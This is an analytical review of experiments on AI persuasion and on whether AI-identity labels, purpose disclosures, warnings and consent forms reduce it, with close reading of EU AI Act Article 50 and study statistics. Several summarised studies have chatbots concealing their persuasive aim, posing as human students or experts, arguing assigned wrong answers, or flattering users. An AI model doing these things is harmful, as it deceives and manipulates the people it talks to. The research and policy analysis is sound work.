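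Some written messages are more like the photograph, because their force depends on who made them. A story about caring for a dying parent loses most of its force if the author is an AI, and so does advice presented as a friend's. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to reduce persuasion more for personal appeals like these. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of research on health communication, offers some support for the idea that the type of argument matters. It describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, but strong arguments made up for part of the loss.

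When a developer tests a model that argues from facts, revealing that an AI wrote the text probably lowers the model's measured persuasiveness only slightly. Disclosure could lower it much more when the model persuades by posing as a human with experiences and loyalties, and a study might then miss much of the deception's effect. None of the experiments with written arguments tested this, because their messages contained no invented personal history.

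### Consent under every label

Even the participants who saw no label in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment knew they were taking part in research. They had given informed consent to what the researchers called a public opinion survey, were earning 15 dollars an hour, and ticked a box to confirm that they had read the message carefully. When they rated the policy again, the question reminded them of their first answer, which must have made it fairly obvious that the researchers were interested in any change. All three groups had these features in common, so comparing the groups cannot show whether the features increased or reduced the change in ratings.

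Study awareness could also change a label's effect. People who are already reading critically because they are in an experiment may not become much warier when they see a label. Someone scrolling through posts at home might become suspicious only because of the label, or might not notice it at all.

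## Telling people their conversation partner is an AI

Unlike readers of a labelled message, people in a chat get replies from the author and can use them to judge whether it is a person or an AI. EU legislators decided that people should not have to work this out for themselves. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required companies that supply chatbots and similar systems to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI.

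### What Article 50(1) requires

The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 50* requires a clear notice that people are interacting with an AI by the start of the first interaction, unless this is "obvious" to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not legally binding, leave the format to the company, but a line in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough. One prominent notice will usually do, although the Commission expects companies to repeat it in riskier settings such as financial advice or AI companions. The Commission also wants the exception read narrowly, because people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one.

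All this is identity disclosure. Article 50(1) does not require a company to reveal what its chatbot is trying to achieve. The guidelines come closest to that for AI agents (software that can book, buy or negotiate on someone's behalf), which should also name the person they are acting for.

An early experiment suggested that disclosing a bot's identity could strongly affect how people treat it. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had people play a cooperation game with a human or a bot, and varied what they were told about their partner. People cooperated more with bots presented as human than with actual humans. Disclosure eliminated this advantage, and players stayed biased against the bots even as the bots kept cooperating. Disclosure also reduced sales in a field experiment with sales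 calls.

A player in such a game has to predict what the partner will do next and may feel less guilty about exploiting a machine, so the partner's identity is directly relevant to the decision. Identity is less directly relevant to whether a tax policy is a good idea, because people can judge the arguments for themselves.

### One chatbot, three disclosures

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested an imitation of the Article 50(1) notice in the last week of July 2026, just before the rule took effect. They recruited 1,500 UK adults through Prolific and gave each person one of 60 policies to discuss. The procedure and policies came from the earlier UK experiments, and the researchers chose these policies because a chatbot had already shifted opinions on them by 10 to 21 points. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 argued for the policy with facts and evidence over two to six rounds. The server running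 it received no information about a person's group, so the chatbot could not adapt to the disclosure.

The control group saw a plain chat window. The second group first had to spend at least ten seconds on the card that identified the chatbot as an AI, which carried the Commission's badge for AI-generated content. A banner above and below the chat also identified the chatbot as an AI throughout the conversation. The third group's card and banner added the purpose disclosure, and the card also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal.

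| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Before-and-after shift towards the policy (0 to 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Disagreed openly during the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Felt deceived (1 to 7) | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |

The half-point gap between the first two groups comes almost entirely from their starting positions. The labelled group began 1.7 points lower, and people who start lower tend to rise further. After adjusting for this, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that the label changed the shift by 0.06 points.

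An estimate close to zero can still be luck, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test to see whether the data ruled out the label reducing or increasing persuasion by 3.7 points or more. They set this bound, which is 0.15 standard deviations, before collecting any data. The test allows a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction, so they checked whether a 90 per cent confidence interval fell between −3.7 and +3.7. The interval ran from −1.97 to 2.08, which ruled out an effect that large in either direction.

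The bound was generous, because a label that removed 3.7 points would have cut persuasion by 29 per cent, which a regulator might call a success. But the data also support a tighter bound of about 2.1 points, or a sixth of the chatbot's effect. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. People had noticed the label, since 97.8 per cent remembered it afterwards.

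Purpose disclosure had a much larger effect, reducing persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95 per cent interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimate was negative for all 60 policies, although the statistical method pulls each policy's estimate towards the average, which makes such uniformity more likely. Participants in this group scored 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale of persuasion knowledge, rated the chatbot 5 points colder out of 100, and thought worse of the campaign behind it. They also wrote slightly more messages than the control group, perhaps because they were arguing. The card revealed the aim, the method and the concealment all at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most.

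Only 79 per cent of the third group remembered the purpose disclosure. To estimate its effect on people who remembered it, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr divided the average difference between the second and third groups (6.66 points in this analysis) by the difference in the share who remembered it (0.777), which gave 8.57 points.

### What the unlabelled group already knew

The same division shows why the experiment reveals so little about whether the partner's identity matters. Nearly everyone in the unlabelled group recognised the AI anyway, so the label changed the belief of only about one person in a hundred. Suppose that mistaking the chatbot for a human doubles its effect, from 13 points to 26. Correcting this mistake in one person in a hundred would lower the average shift by only 0.13 points, far too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

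The equivalence test therefore puts a limit on a label's effect on people who already know they are talking to an AI, but no useful limit on what would happen if they did not know. The result does count against the possibility that a constant reminder makes people warier of an AI they have already recognised.

The chatbot had not told the control group that it was an AI, and a search of the transcripts found no conversation in which it said so unprompted. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that participants recognised it by its polished style and the amount of information it gave, about two checkable claims per message. The setting probably helped, because someone paid to chat in an online survey in 2026 has good reason to expect an AI. Almost 30 per cent of the control group even remembered seeing an AI label, though they had not been shown one.

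Participants answered the question about their partner at the end, so their answers do not show when they realised it was an AI. Someone who worked it out in the last round would count as knowing, even if most of the persuasion had already happened. A label might also have turned suspicion into certainty, and the final question would not have detected this.

An unlabelled chatbot that 98 per cent of people recognise as AI may come close to the exception for obvious AI in Article 50(1). The rule benefits people who would otherwise mistake an AI for a human, and this experiment included hardly any such people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr make a similar point about social media feeds, where people may not know who or what produced a post.

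### Comparing right and wrong guesses

In other experiments, more people misjudged their partner, and researchers compared those who guessed human with those who guessed AI. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, paired 900 people with GPT-4 or a live human for short online debates, then asked which they had faced. About three in four of those who debated GPT-4 recognised it, while those who debated a human did no better than chance.

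People who believed they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's side, with 37 per cent higher odds of greater agreement (interval 3 to 83 per cent). If 30 per cent of people would otherwise have reached a given level of agreement, that increase in odds would raise the share to 37 per cent. *Author Correction* (Salvi and colleagues, 2026) weakened a claim about personalised arguments but did not change this result.

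Taken at face value, this means that an AI would lose influence by passing as human, but a later experiment suggests the opposite. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with "an advisor", which was either GPT-5 or another participant. The adviser argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, whether right or wrong. GPT-5's messages were four times as long as the human advisers', and 94 per cent of the people who talked to it recognised it as an AI.

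GPT-5 persuaded 89 per cent of the people who thought it was human and 69 per cent of the others. But only nine people thought it was human, and if two fewer of them had been persuaded, the gap would have disappeared. Among people with a human adviser, about half guessed that the adviser was an AI, and they were not persuaded significantly more or less often than the rest.

Even with thousands of wrong guesses, this kind of comparison could mislead, because nobody assigns the guesses at random. Suppose beliefs about the partner have no effect at all, and 200 people debate a chatbot. Half happen to get strong arguments, which persuade 60 out of 100, and half get weak ones, which persuade 20. Strong arguments also sound more like an AI, so 80 people in the first half guess AI and only 40 in the second. Of the 120 who guess AI, 56 change their minds, or 47 per cent. Of the 80 who guess human,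 24 do, or 30 per cent. This gap of 17 percentage points comes entirely from the difference in the strength of the arguments.

Being persuaded may also have influenced people's guesses about their partner. Salvi and colleagues mention that people may have inferred that their partner was an AI from how well it argued. The opposite inference is just as plausible, since someone who felt understood and changed their mind might conclude that only a person could have persuaded them. Salvi and colleagues also suggest that the belief itself may matter, because losing an argument to a machine may be easier to admit than losing to a person. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

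Asking earlier would avoid some of this, but the question itself could make people suspicious. Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask in their comparison of AI with expert humans, because most participants had several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones.

### Presenting the AI as a human

To measure how believing that a partner is an AI affects persuasion, researchers have to assign that belief separately from the partner's actual identity. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, truthfully told Hebrew speakers in advance whether their partner was a person or a bot. In live chats on Telegram, people changed 19 per cent of their answers after talking to a bot and 24 per cent after talking to a person, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because the labels were true, the two groups differed in their partners as well as their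 beliefs. The bot could have argued better than the people did but lost some influence because of its label, which would have produced the same result.

Researchers can instead have the same model write to everyone and mislead some participants about who is writing. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) did this with 955 people in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory, or another belief that most experts would reject, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then had a two-round chat with GPT-4o, which tried to talk them out of it. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", and also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style.

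From before to after the conversation, confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the partner's description nor the writing style made a significant difference. Boissin and colleagues concluded that the persuasion comes from the facts and evidence, regardless of who appears to present them.

The deception only partly worked, though. The researchers never told anyone that the expert was human, and when they asked for comments at the end, 45 per cent of the expert group clearly described a person. Another 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Between 45 and 79 per cent of the group therefore believed the expert was human, so the effect of the label would be only 45 to 79 per cent as large as the effect of the belief. Leaving out the people who suspected an AI did not change the result, but this comparison is again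 based on guesses, as Boissin and colleagues acknowledge.

They supported their conclusion with a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model accounts for the data than another. It favoured a model without the partner's identity by more than 500,000 to 1. That model also left out the writing style and every interaction, six terms in all, so the figure does not measure the evidence about identity alone. A rough calculation from the published results suggests that the experiment could have missed an identity effect of nearly 4 points, when the average fall in confidence was less than 8. In *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), Boissin said that the source of a message may still matter in other settings.

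More people also dropped out of the expert group, 47.5 per cent against 42.7 per cent. This does not seem to have hidden an effect, because the result stayed the same when the researchers assumed everyone who dropped out had kept their original belief.

An "expert" differs from an AI both in seeming human and in having authority. *Artificial Influence?*, by Goel and her colleagues, reports an experiment that separated these two differences, which Goel (2025) also describes in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*. In the experiment, 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief discussed that belief with ChatGPT for up to five rounds. Participants believed they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them.

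ChatGPT was more persuasive when it posed as an expert than under its own name, but posing as a fellow respondent gave it no detectable advantage. If this holds more widely, a campaign would gain little by passing its bots off as ordinary voters, but more by passing them off as experts such as doctors.

### A human label that nearly doubled the effect

Another experiment on conspiracy beliefs found that an AI was much more persuasive when it was presented as a human who claimed no expertise. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people in the UK and the US who disliked the Covid-19 vaccine. Each participant debated Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds about a conspiracy theory they believed in. One group knew it was an AI, while another believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee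 social worker. To keep up the pretence, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours.

Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7 points among participants who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who believed they were talking to a human. The difference was 5.9 points (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 9.2). Confidence hardly changed in a control group that chatted with the AI about the fire service. Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite effect of disclosure, because they expected people to see a machine as more neutral and to feel less embarrassed about conceding to it. Participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and as a greater threat to their freedom and self-image.

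Part of the gap may come from the researchers' decision to remove 87 people who saw through the deception, about a third of the human-label group. They had no reason to remove similar people from the AI-label group. If those people were also more skeptical of their partner's arguments, removing them may have left the human-label group easier to persuade.

The AI-label group should contain a similar number of such sceptics. If talking to an openly labelled AI did not move them at all, the others in that group must have moved by about 10.4 points to produce its average of 7. Comparing only the non-sceptics in each group would then reduce the gap from 5.9 points to 2.5. The removals could explain the whole gap only if talking to the labelled AI had made sceptics about 5 points more confident in the conspiracy theory, which seems unlikely.

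Writing style may also have contributed to the difference between the groups. A second copy of the model rewrote both groups' messages to sound human, which made the messages blunter and less polite. People may forgive this in a student more easily than in a chatbot. Ballot and colleagues doubt this explanation, because writing style had no effect in Boissin and colleagues' experiment.

They suggest two reasons why their result differs from the earlier one. People may care more about the source when their own health is at stake, and may have become more suspicious of chatbots in the meantime. The second reason fits poorly with the long-term decline in aversion to AI that Zehnle and colleagues found, although most of the studies they pooled were not about chatbots.

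But the two experiments may not conflict much. If people's believing that their partner is human adds 5.9 points, then an "expert" whom 45 to 79 per cent of people take for a human should add between 2.7 and 4.6 points, which is about the smallest difference Boissin and colleagues could have detected. If the belief adds only 2.5 points, the expected difference is between 1 and 2 points, which they would probably have missed.

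These figures give a rough idea of how much a consented study might understate the AI's effect if nearly everyone in it recognises the AI. Suppose that 40 per cent of people outside the study would take the same chatbot for a human, and that this belief adds 2.5 to 5.9 points. The average shift among everyone who talks to it would then be 1 to 2.4 points higher than in the study. The gain from posing as human could be larger outside a study than in Ballot and colleagues' experiment, because their participants had all told Prolific they were willing to take part in research involving deception. They therefore had a reason to be suspicious of a trainee social worker in an online chat, and about a third of them were.

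## Telling people the AI is trying to persuade them

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing the chatbot's identity alone did not change its influence, but disclosing its purpose as well halved that influence. Some consent forms also reveal the purpose. A form that describes research on whether AI can change political opinions might act as a weaker version of their disclosure, while one that mentions only a chat about politics might not. How much consent distorts the results therefore depends partly on how much people need to read before they begin to resist.

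### A warning before the conversation

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a milder warning on 3,208 Americans in two experiments with preregistered analysis plans. Participants gave informed consent, rated their attitudes, talked to an AI for at least three exchanges, and rated their attitudes again. The researchers instructed the AI to argue against each participant's initial position. If the first rating was close to the middle, they chose the AI's side at random.

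Before the conversation, some participants read a general warning that language models can sound confident and persuasive without being accurate or balanced. It explained that models sometimes make honest mistakes, but may also have motives beyond giving accurate information, because people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. It added that models may present information selectively and emphasise one side. The warning did not mention that the AI in the study would do any of this.

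In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome was an average of five items. Four were ratings on matters such as denser housing and zoning reform, and the fifth was a choice of whether 100 dollars should go to a charity that opposes gentrification or one that promotes mixed-use building. The general warning reduced the AI's effect on this average by 1.81 points out of 100 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.89).

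In the second study, 1,216 people talked to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. A third group read the general warning and then a specific one, which said that this AI had been instructed to persuade them to agree (or disagree) on the question they had answered. The general warning reduced the change in opinion from before to after the conversation by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance. The two warnings together reduced it by 3.50 points, which was just significant. Disclosing this AI's purpose therefore added only about 0.3 points to the effect of the general warning, although the data are consistent with a difference of about 3 points in either direction.

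In the second experiment, 11.6 per cent of people quit after the specific warning, compared with 7.9 per cent of those who got no warning. The difference could be due to chance, but people who are not paid to stay might quit in larger numbers.

### A quarter or a half?

Orchinik and Rand's main result is that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1 per cent (interval 36.8 to 59.5). The general warning alone reduced it by 45.9 per cent (33.4 to 58.4). To calculate these percentages, they split the data into 32 comparisons, two from the first experiment (facts and emotional appeals) and 30 from the second (two warnings on each of 15 topics). In each comparison, they divided the warning's effect by the shift in the unwarned group. For example, if unwarned people moved by 10 points and warned people by 6, the reduction was 40 per cent. They averaged the 32 percentages, giving more weight to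 the more precise ones.

Averaging the effects in points makes the warnings look weaker, but this calculation is also unreliable. The average reduction was 2.06 points and the average shift without a warning was 8.42, which suggests that the warnings removed only about a quarter of the shift. However, the interval around 8.42 runs from 0.50 to 16.34. With this many participants, that probably means the AI moved people much further in one experiment than in the other. If unwarned people moved by 4 points in the first experiment and 13 in the second, for example, the general warning would have removed 45 per cent of the shift in the first and 25 per cent in the second. The 2.06 points come mostly from the larger first experiment, while the 8.42 would reflect both about equally, so dividing one by the other would give too low a percentage.

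Small samples may also have inflated the 48 per cent. The second experiment had only about 27 people per group on each topic, so an unwarned group's shift could easily be unusually large by chance. The warning would then seem to have removed more of that shift than it did. Dividing by a larger shift also makes the resulting percentage look more precise, so it counts for more in the average.

There is also an error in the opposite direction. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, and the AI was nearly always arguing in that direction. Some of the shift in the unwarned groups was therefore not persuasion, so the warnings must have reduced persuasion by a larger share than they reduced the total shift. A reduction of between a quarter and a half seems a fair reading of the two experiments.

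### Warnings about a flattering AI

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2026) found that warnings changed what people thought of a sycophantic chatbot but had little effect on its influence. Sycophantic AI systems tend to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. The researchers asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

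One group saw no label, and another saw a banner with the words "This chatbot is AI, not human". A third group saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth saw the same warning with an added statement that this harms relationships and well-being. The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The two warnings made people trust the chatbot less, find it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the warnings did not reliably make people less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise and make amends.

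Despite these results, the banners may still have reduced the chatbot's influence. Before collecting data, Ibrahim and colleagues chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about. They tested the two stronger banners on two measures of influence, and three of the four results are consistent with an improvement larger than that. For instance, the fourth group's banner could have reduced people's certainty that they were right by as much as 0.20 standard deviations, though the best estimate is 0.09.

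Nobody can calculate what share of the chatbot's influence that would be, because every participant talked to the flattering version. If flattery had raised people's certainty by 0.3 standard deviations, the best estimate would be a 30 per cent reduction, and anything up to two thirds would be consistent with the data. That range includes Orchinik and Rand's result. But the estimates for making amends were closer to zero, so the banners may really have been weaker than the political warnings.

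If so, the most likely reason is the direction of the influence. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots argued against people's opinions, so people who expected this had a position to defend, whereas resisting flattery requires people to argue against themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may also work by making people feel understood and cared for, a feeling that none of the banners reduced. The difference between personal and political topics seems a less likely explanation, since Ibrahim and colleagues cite work by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not stop a flattering AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

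The banners also described a habit of the chatbot without mentioning a motive. "May agree with and validate you" sounds like a software defect, whereas a chatbot that people can instruct to manipulate others may be serving someone's interests, and persuasion knowledge is mostly about such interests. But disclosing a motive does not always help. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, even a warning that the chatbot would promote some products did not seem enough for shoppers to notice its persuasion.

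Lower trust does not explain the difference between the experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues' banners reduced trust in the chatbot but did not clearly change its influence. In Orchinik and Rand's experiment, warnings reduced the chatbot's influence, and trust in generative AI did not change significantly. Orchinik and Rand asked about AI in general, though, so people may still have become warier of the particular chatbot they were talking to.

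### Noticing a bias without a warning

People can also become suspicious without any warning. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found this in a study of 299 American Democrats and Republicans. Each talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that had a liberal bias, a conservative bias or neither. Participants knew they were using an AI, but not that it might be biased. They asked it about obscure political topics in one task and took its advice on dividing a city's budget in another. On average, Democrats with the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5.

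Afterwards, 54 per cent of the people who had talked to a biased model thought it was likely or definitely biased, but the model had influenced them about as much as it had everyone else.

This is weak evidence that awareness offers no protection, because awareness, like guesses about a partner's identity, was not randomly assigned. A model that pushed its view harder would have been both more persuasive and easier to recognise as biased, which could have hidden any resistance among people who noticed. Only about 100 people noticed the bias, and Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. They also asked about bias only after both tasks, when any influence had already happened.

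Noticing a slant is also different from knowing that someone is trying to persuade you. On the obscure topics, 81 per cent of participants' first messages asked what the topic was. A person who has never heard of covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to leave, may sense that an explanation is one-sided but not know what it leaves out.

### Older research on forewarning

Psychologists had studied warnings about persuasion for decades before chatbots. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined experiments in which people were warned that they would hear a case against their own view. In 17 comparisons, warned people were 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded than people who heard the same case without a warning. In the seven studies that compared them with people who had heard neither a warning nor an argument, warned people still moved 0.21 standard deviations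 towards the speaker's position. The purpose disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, so the response to being told that an AI is trying to persuade looks fairly similar.

The content of the warning made little difference. Resistance was about the same whether people learned only that someone would try to persuade them, only the topic and the speaker's position, or both. Orchinik and Rand also found similar effects for general and specific warnings.

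Personal involvement mattered much more. In some experiments, researchers told students about a new university policy, such as a compulsory final exam, that would start either soon enough to affect them or years later. Across six experiments that compared high and low involvement, warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the issue affected people directly or mattered to them, and by 0.01 when it did not. The 0.92 figure is probably too high because it includes two small experiments with effects above 2 standard deviations, but the other four also point to more resistance on average when people were involved.

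Most consented studies of AI persuasion use issues that participants care about only moderately. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants, for example, rated the importance of their issue at about 43 out of 100. Awareness might therefore protect people more when a chatbot argues about their savings than when it argues about carbon policy. This may not apply to flattery, even on a personal subject. Wood and Quinn found no significant effect of warnings about arguments for a person's own side, but they had only four such studies, and all four measured attitudes before the argument.

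A warning seems to work by prompting people to think of counterarguments. Time alone does not seem to be enough. In studies that measured attitudes after the warning and before the argument, waiting 2 to 10 minutes did not reliably increase resistance. Warned people who wrote down their thoughts before the argument resisted strongly, by 0.64 standard deviations, whereas an unrelated task between the warning and the argument removed the effect. The last two results come from only three studies each.

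Participants in an AI study often do something unrelated between giving consent and starting the chat. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants took a writing test and attention checks, so they may have stopped thinking about the consent form by the time the chat began. But just before the chat, they also had to explain their opinion of the policy. That is much closer to writing down one's thoughts than the earlier tasks were, and it could have revived any remaining wariness.

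### How far a consent form resembles a warning

The warnings in these experiments were more explicit than many consent forms. In the UK experiments that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr adapted, the consent form mentioned only that participants might talk to an AI.

| What people read | Reveals that this AI will try to persuade them | Names its position | Measured reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
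| Consent form: the study may involve an AI | No | No | Unknown |
| General warning: people can instruct AI to persuade or manipulate | No | No | 1.8 and 3.2 points |
| General and specific warnings together | Yes | Yes | 3.5 points |
| Purpose disclosure, with the AI's instructions | Yes | Yes | 6.8 points |

The studies used different models, topics and questions, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, the card with the largest effect had its warning in a highlighted box beginning with "Important" and quoted the chatbot's instructions word for word. A line such as "you will discuss politics with a chatbot" conveys almost none of this. It may be closer to the plain AI label, which had no detectable effect on people who had already recognised the AI.

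The general warning gives more reason to worry about consent forms, because it worked about as well as the specific one without containing any accusation against the AI in the study. A consent form that mentions research on AI persuasion could prompt the same suspicion. If the form reduced persuasion by 46 per cent, as the general warning did by Orchinik and Rand's calculation, a measured shift of 10 points would have been 18.5 points without it. If the reduction were 25 per cent, the shift without the form would have been 13.3 points, and if it were a fifth of 46 per cent, about 11.

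The smaller corrections seem more plausible for most consent forms. These forms also cover payment and data protection, and regular survey takers have seen dozens of them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the purpose disclosure may have less effect once people get used to it, and a fifth of those who saw it did not remember it afterwards. A consent form can also reassure people by showing that a university is responsible for the study. Researchers also have a reason to keep the form vague. Wood and Quinn point out that laboratory experiments usually avoid warning participants of a coming appeal, partly to change attitudes as much as possible.

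The effect of the warnings is evidence that consent does not put people fully on guard. Everyone in Orchinik and Rand's experiments had agreed to take part in research, including the people who saw no warning. If consent had already made them as suspicious as they could be, adding a paragraph about AI would have had no effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results support the same conclusion. Participants who saw no disclosure scored about 4.6 out of 7 for persuasion knowledge after the chat, so many of them had some idea of what the chatbot was doing, but disclosing its purpose still halved the shift.

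This shows that consented participants can still become much more resistant to persuasion, but not how much more resistant being in the study has already made them. Researchers could measure part of that effect by randomly assigning participants a consent form that mentions persuasion or one that mentions only a conversation with an AI, and explaining the difference in the debriefing. This would still not measure the effect of knowing about the study.

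### Resisting and appearing to resist

Warned participants may also report less change than they feel. After reading that AI can manipulate people, they might worry that moving the slider towards the AI's position would make them look gullible, or they might guess that the researchers hope the warning will work. Either thought could lead someone whose view moved 10 points to report 7. That 3-point difference is larger than the average reduction in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, which was about 2 points. Part of a warning's measured effect could therefore be a demand effect, which would make the warning seem more protective than it is.

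Wood and Quinn's review shows that warnings can change ratings without changing opinions for long. When people expected a talk arguing against their view, they often moved towards the speaker's position before it began, especially if they expected an expert. Wood and Quinn attribute this to self-image, since people who already partly agree will feel less easily led afterwards. When the researchers cancelled the talk, the shift largely disappeared.

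Some results suggest that demand effects are not the whole explanation. If Orchinik and Rand's participants had just given the answers the warning seemed to call for, they should have reported much less trust in AI, but their trust fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who knew the chatbot's purpose were twice as likely to disagree with it openly during the chat, before they rated the policy again. Demand effects might explain more of Ibrahim and colleagues' results. A banner describing a chatbot as flattering makes it fairly obvious how to rate its objectivity, but not whether to apologise to a friend.

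A delayed survey could help show whether the warning reduced persuasion or led people to hide it. Suppose that, immediately after the chat, unwarned people report a shift of 8 points and warned people report 4. A month later, in a survey that seems unrelated, unwarned people still show 6 of their 8 points. If the warning halved persuasion, warned people should now be about 3 points above where they started. If they had shifted just as far as unwarned people but hidden it, the figure should be closer to 6. A result in between would be ambiguous, because people might also forget the warning sooner than the arguments and become more persuaded over time. Orchinik and Rand report no delayed survey.

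Choices with consequences would also help, because they discourage people from pretending to resist. Orchinik and Rand included one, the 100-dollar donation, but reported it only as part of the average. The donation made up a fifth of the score, so the whole 1.81-point effect could have come from 9 per cent of people choosing the other charity, or from a change of about 2.3 points in each of the four ratings with no effect on the donation.

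*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured only people's choices. Its 274 participants either watched a video on the history of AI or took a tutorial in which they played a language model in training and saw examples of manipulation. A chatbot then asked them for a charity donation, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or recommended a hotel. The tutorial lowered the odds that people complied with the chatbot by 42 per cent (interval 4 to 65). If half of the video group complied, for example, about 37 per cent of the tutorial group would.

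This suggests that knowing more about AI can change what people do as well as what they report. But the tutorial taught far more than any consent form, and participants still knew that researchers would see their choices. Almog's experiment with blurred images suggests that even a financial cost may not remove the wish to look independent. The most convincing test would be a choice people make later, in private, with no visible connection to the study.

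## Do participants report what researchers want to hear?

Researchers do not have to wait weeks for a private choice to find out whether participants try to please them. They can tell some participants which result they expect, tell the others nothing, and see whether the answers differ. In a persuasion study, some people might read before the chat that the researchers expect it to increase support for net zero. If the AI then moved these people 12 points further than a control group who had read the same thing, but moved people who had read nothing by only 10 points, knowing the hypothesis would have added 2 points:

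effect of the cue = (AI group − control group, both told) − (AI group − control group, neither told)

This test picks up only differential demand.

### Telling people the hypothesis

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether telling participants what researchers expect changes their responses. They repeated well-known political science experiments in five online surveys with more than 12,000 people. In one experiment, participants chose between two news stories, a choice in which people usually prefer an outlet that favours their own party. Some participants read that the researchers expected this preference. In a later survey, others read that the researchers expected the reverse, because people like to think of themselves as open-minded. Neither message made participants more likely to choose as the researchers said they expected, and similar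 messages made no detectable difference in the other experiments.

However, participants did not learn much from the messages. Without any hint, a third of them could pick the right hypothesis from a list. In the first survey, telling them the hypothesis outright raised that share by only 14 to 19 percentage points. Even if learning the hypothesis added 10 points to the effect for everyone who learned it, the average effect would have grown by less than 2 points, which is easy to miss. A blog post, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), credits a researcher called Sood with a blunter version of this objection, that demand effects may be absent because participants aren't paying attention.

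Inattention would do much less to protect a study of AI persuasion from demand effects, because participants spend about ten minutes writing replies and researchers often remove those who fail attention checks. When de Quidt and colleagues gave similar cues to a representative panel of Americans, those who passed an attention test responded significantly more than those who failed.

People can also shift their answers when given a reason to. Mummolo and Peterson offered some participants 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, the offer increased the measured effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment on attacking a foreign country and by about 5 points in one on welfare. The offer had no detectable effect among people recruited through a survey company, or on average across all the experiments.

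Mummolo and Peterson conclude that most survey participants could not produce a demand effect even if they tried. Each person in their experiments saw only one version of the material, so anyone who wanted to help the researchers had to imagine the other version and work out how answers to the two should differ. Helping is much easier in a persuasion study, where the participant only has to move the slider towards the side the chatbot argued for.

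Mummolo and Peterson also made a pessimistic estimate of how much demand effects could have inflated their results. People who had guessed the purpose of one experiment showed effects about 6 points larger in the next, though this difference could be due to chance. If demand effects caused all of it, they would have raised the average effect from about 18 points to at most 21.

### Why the evidence looks mixed

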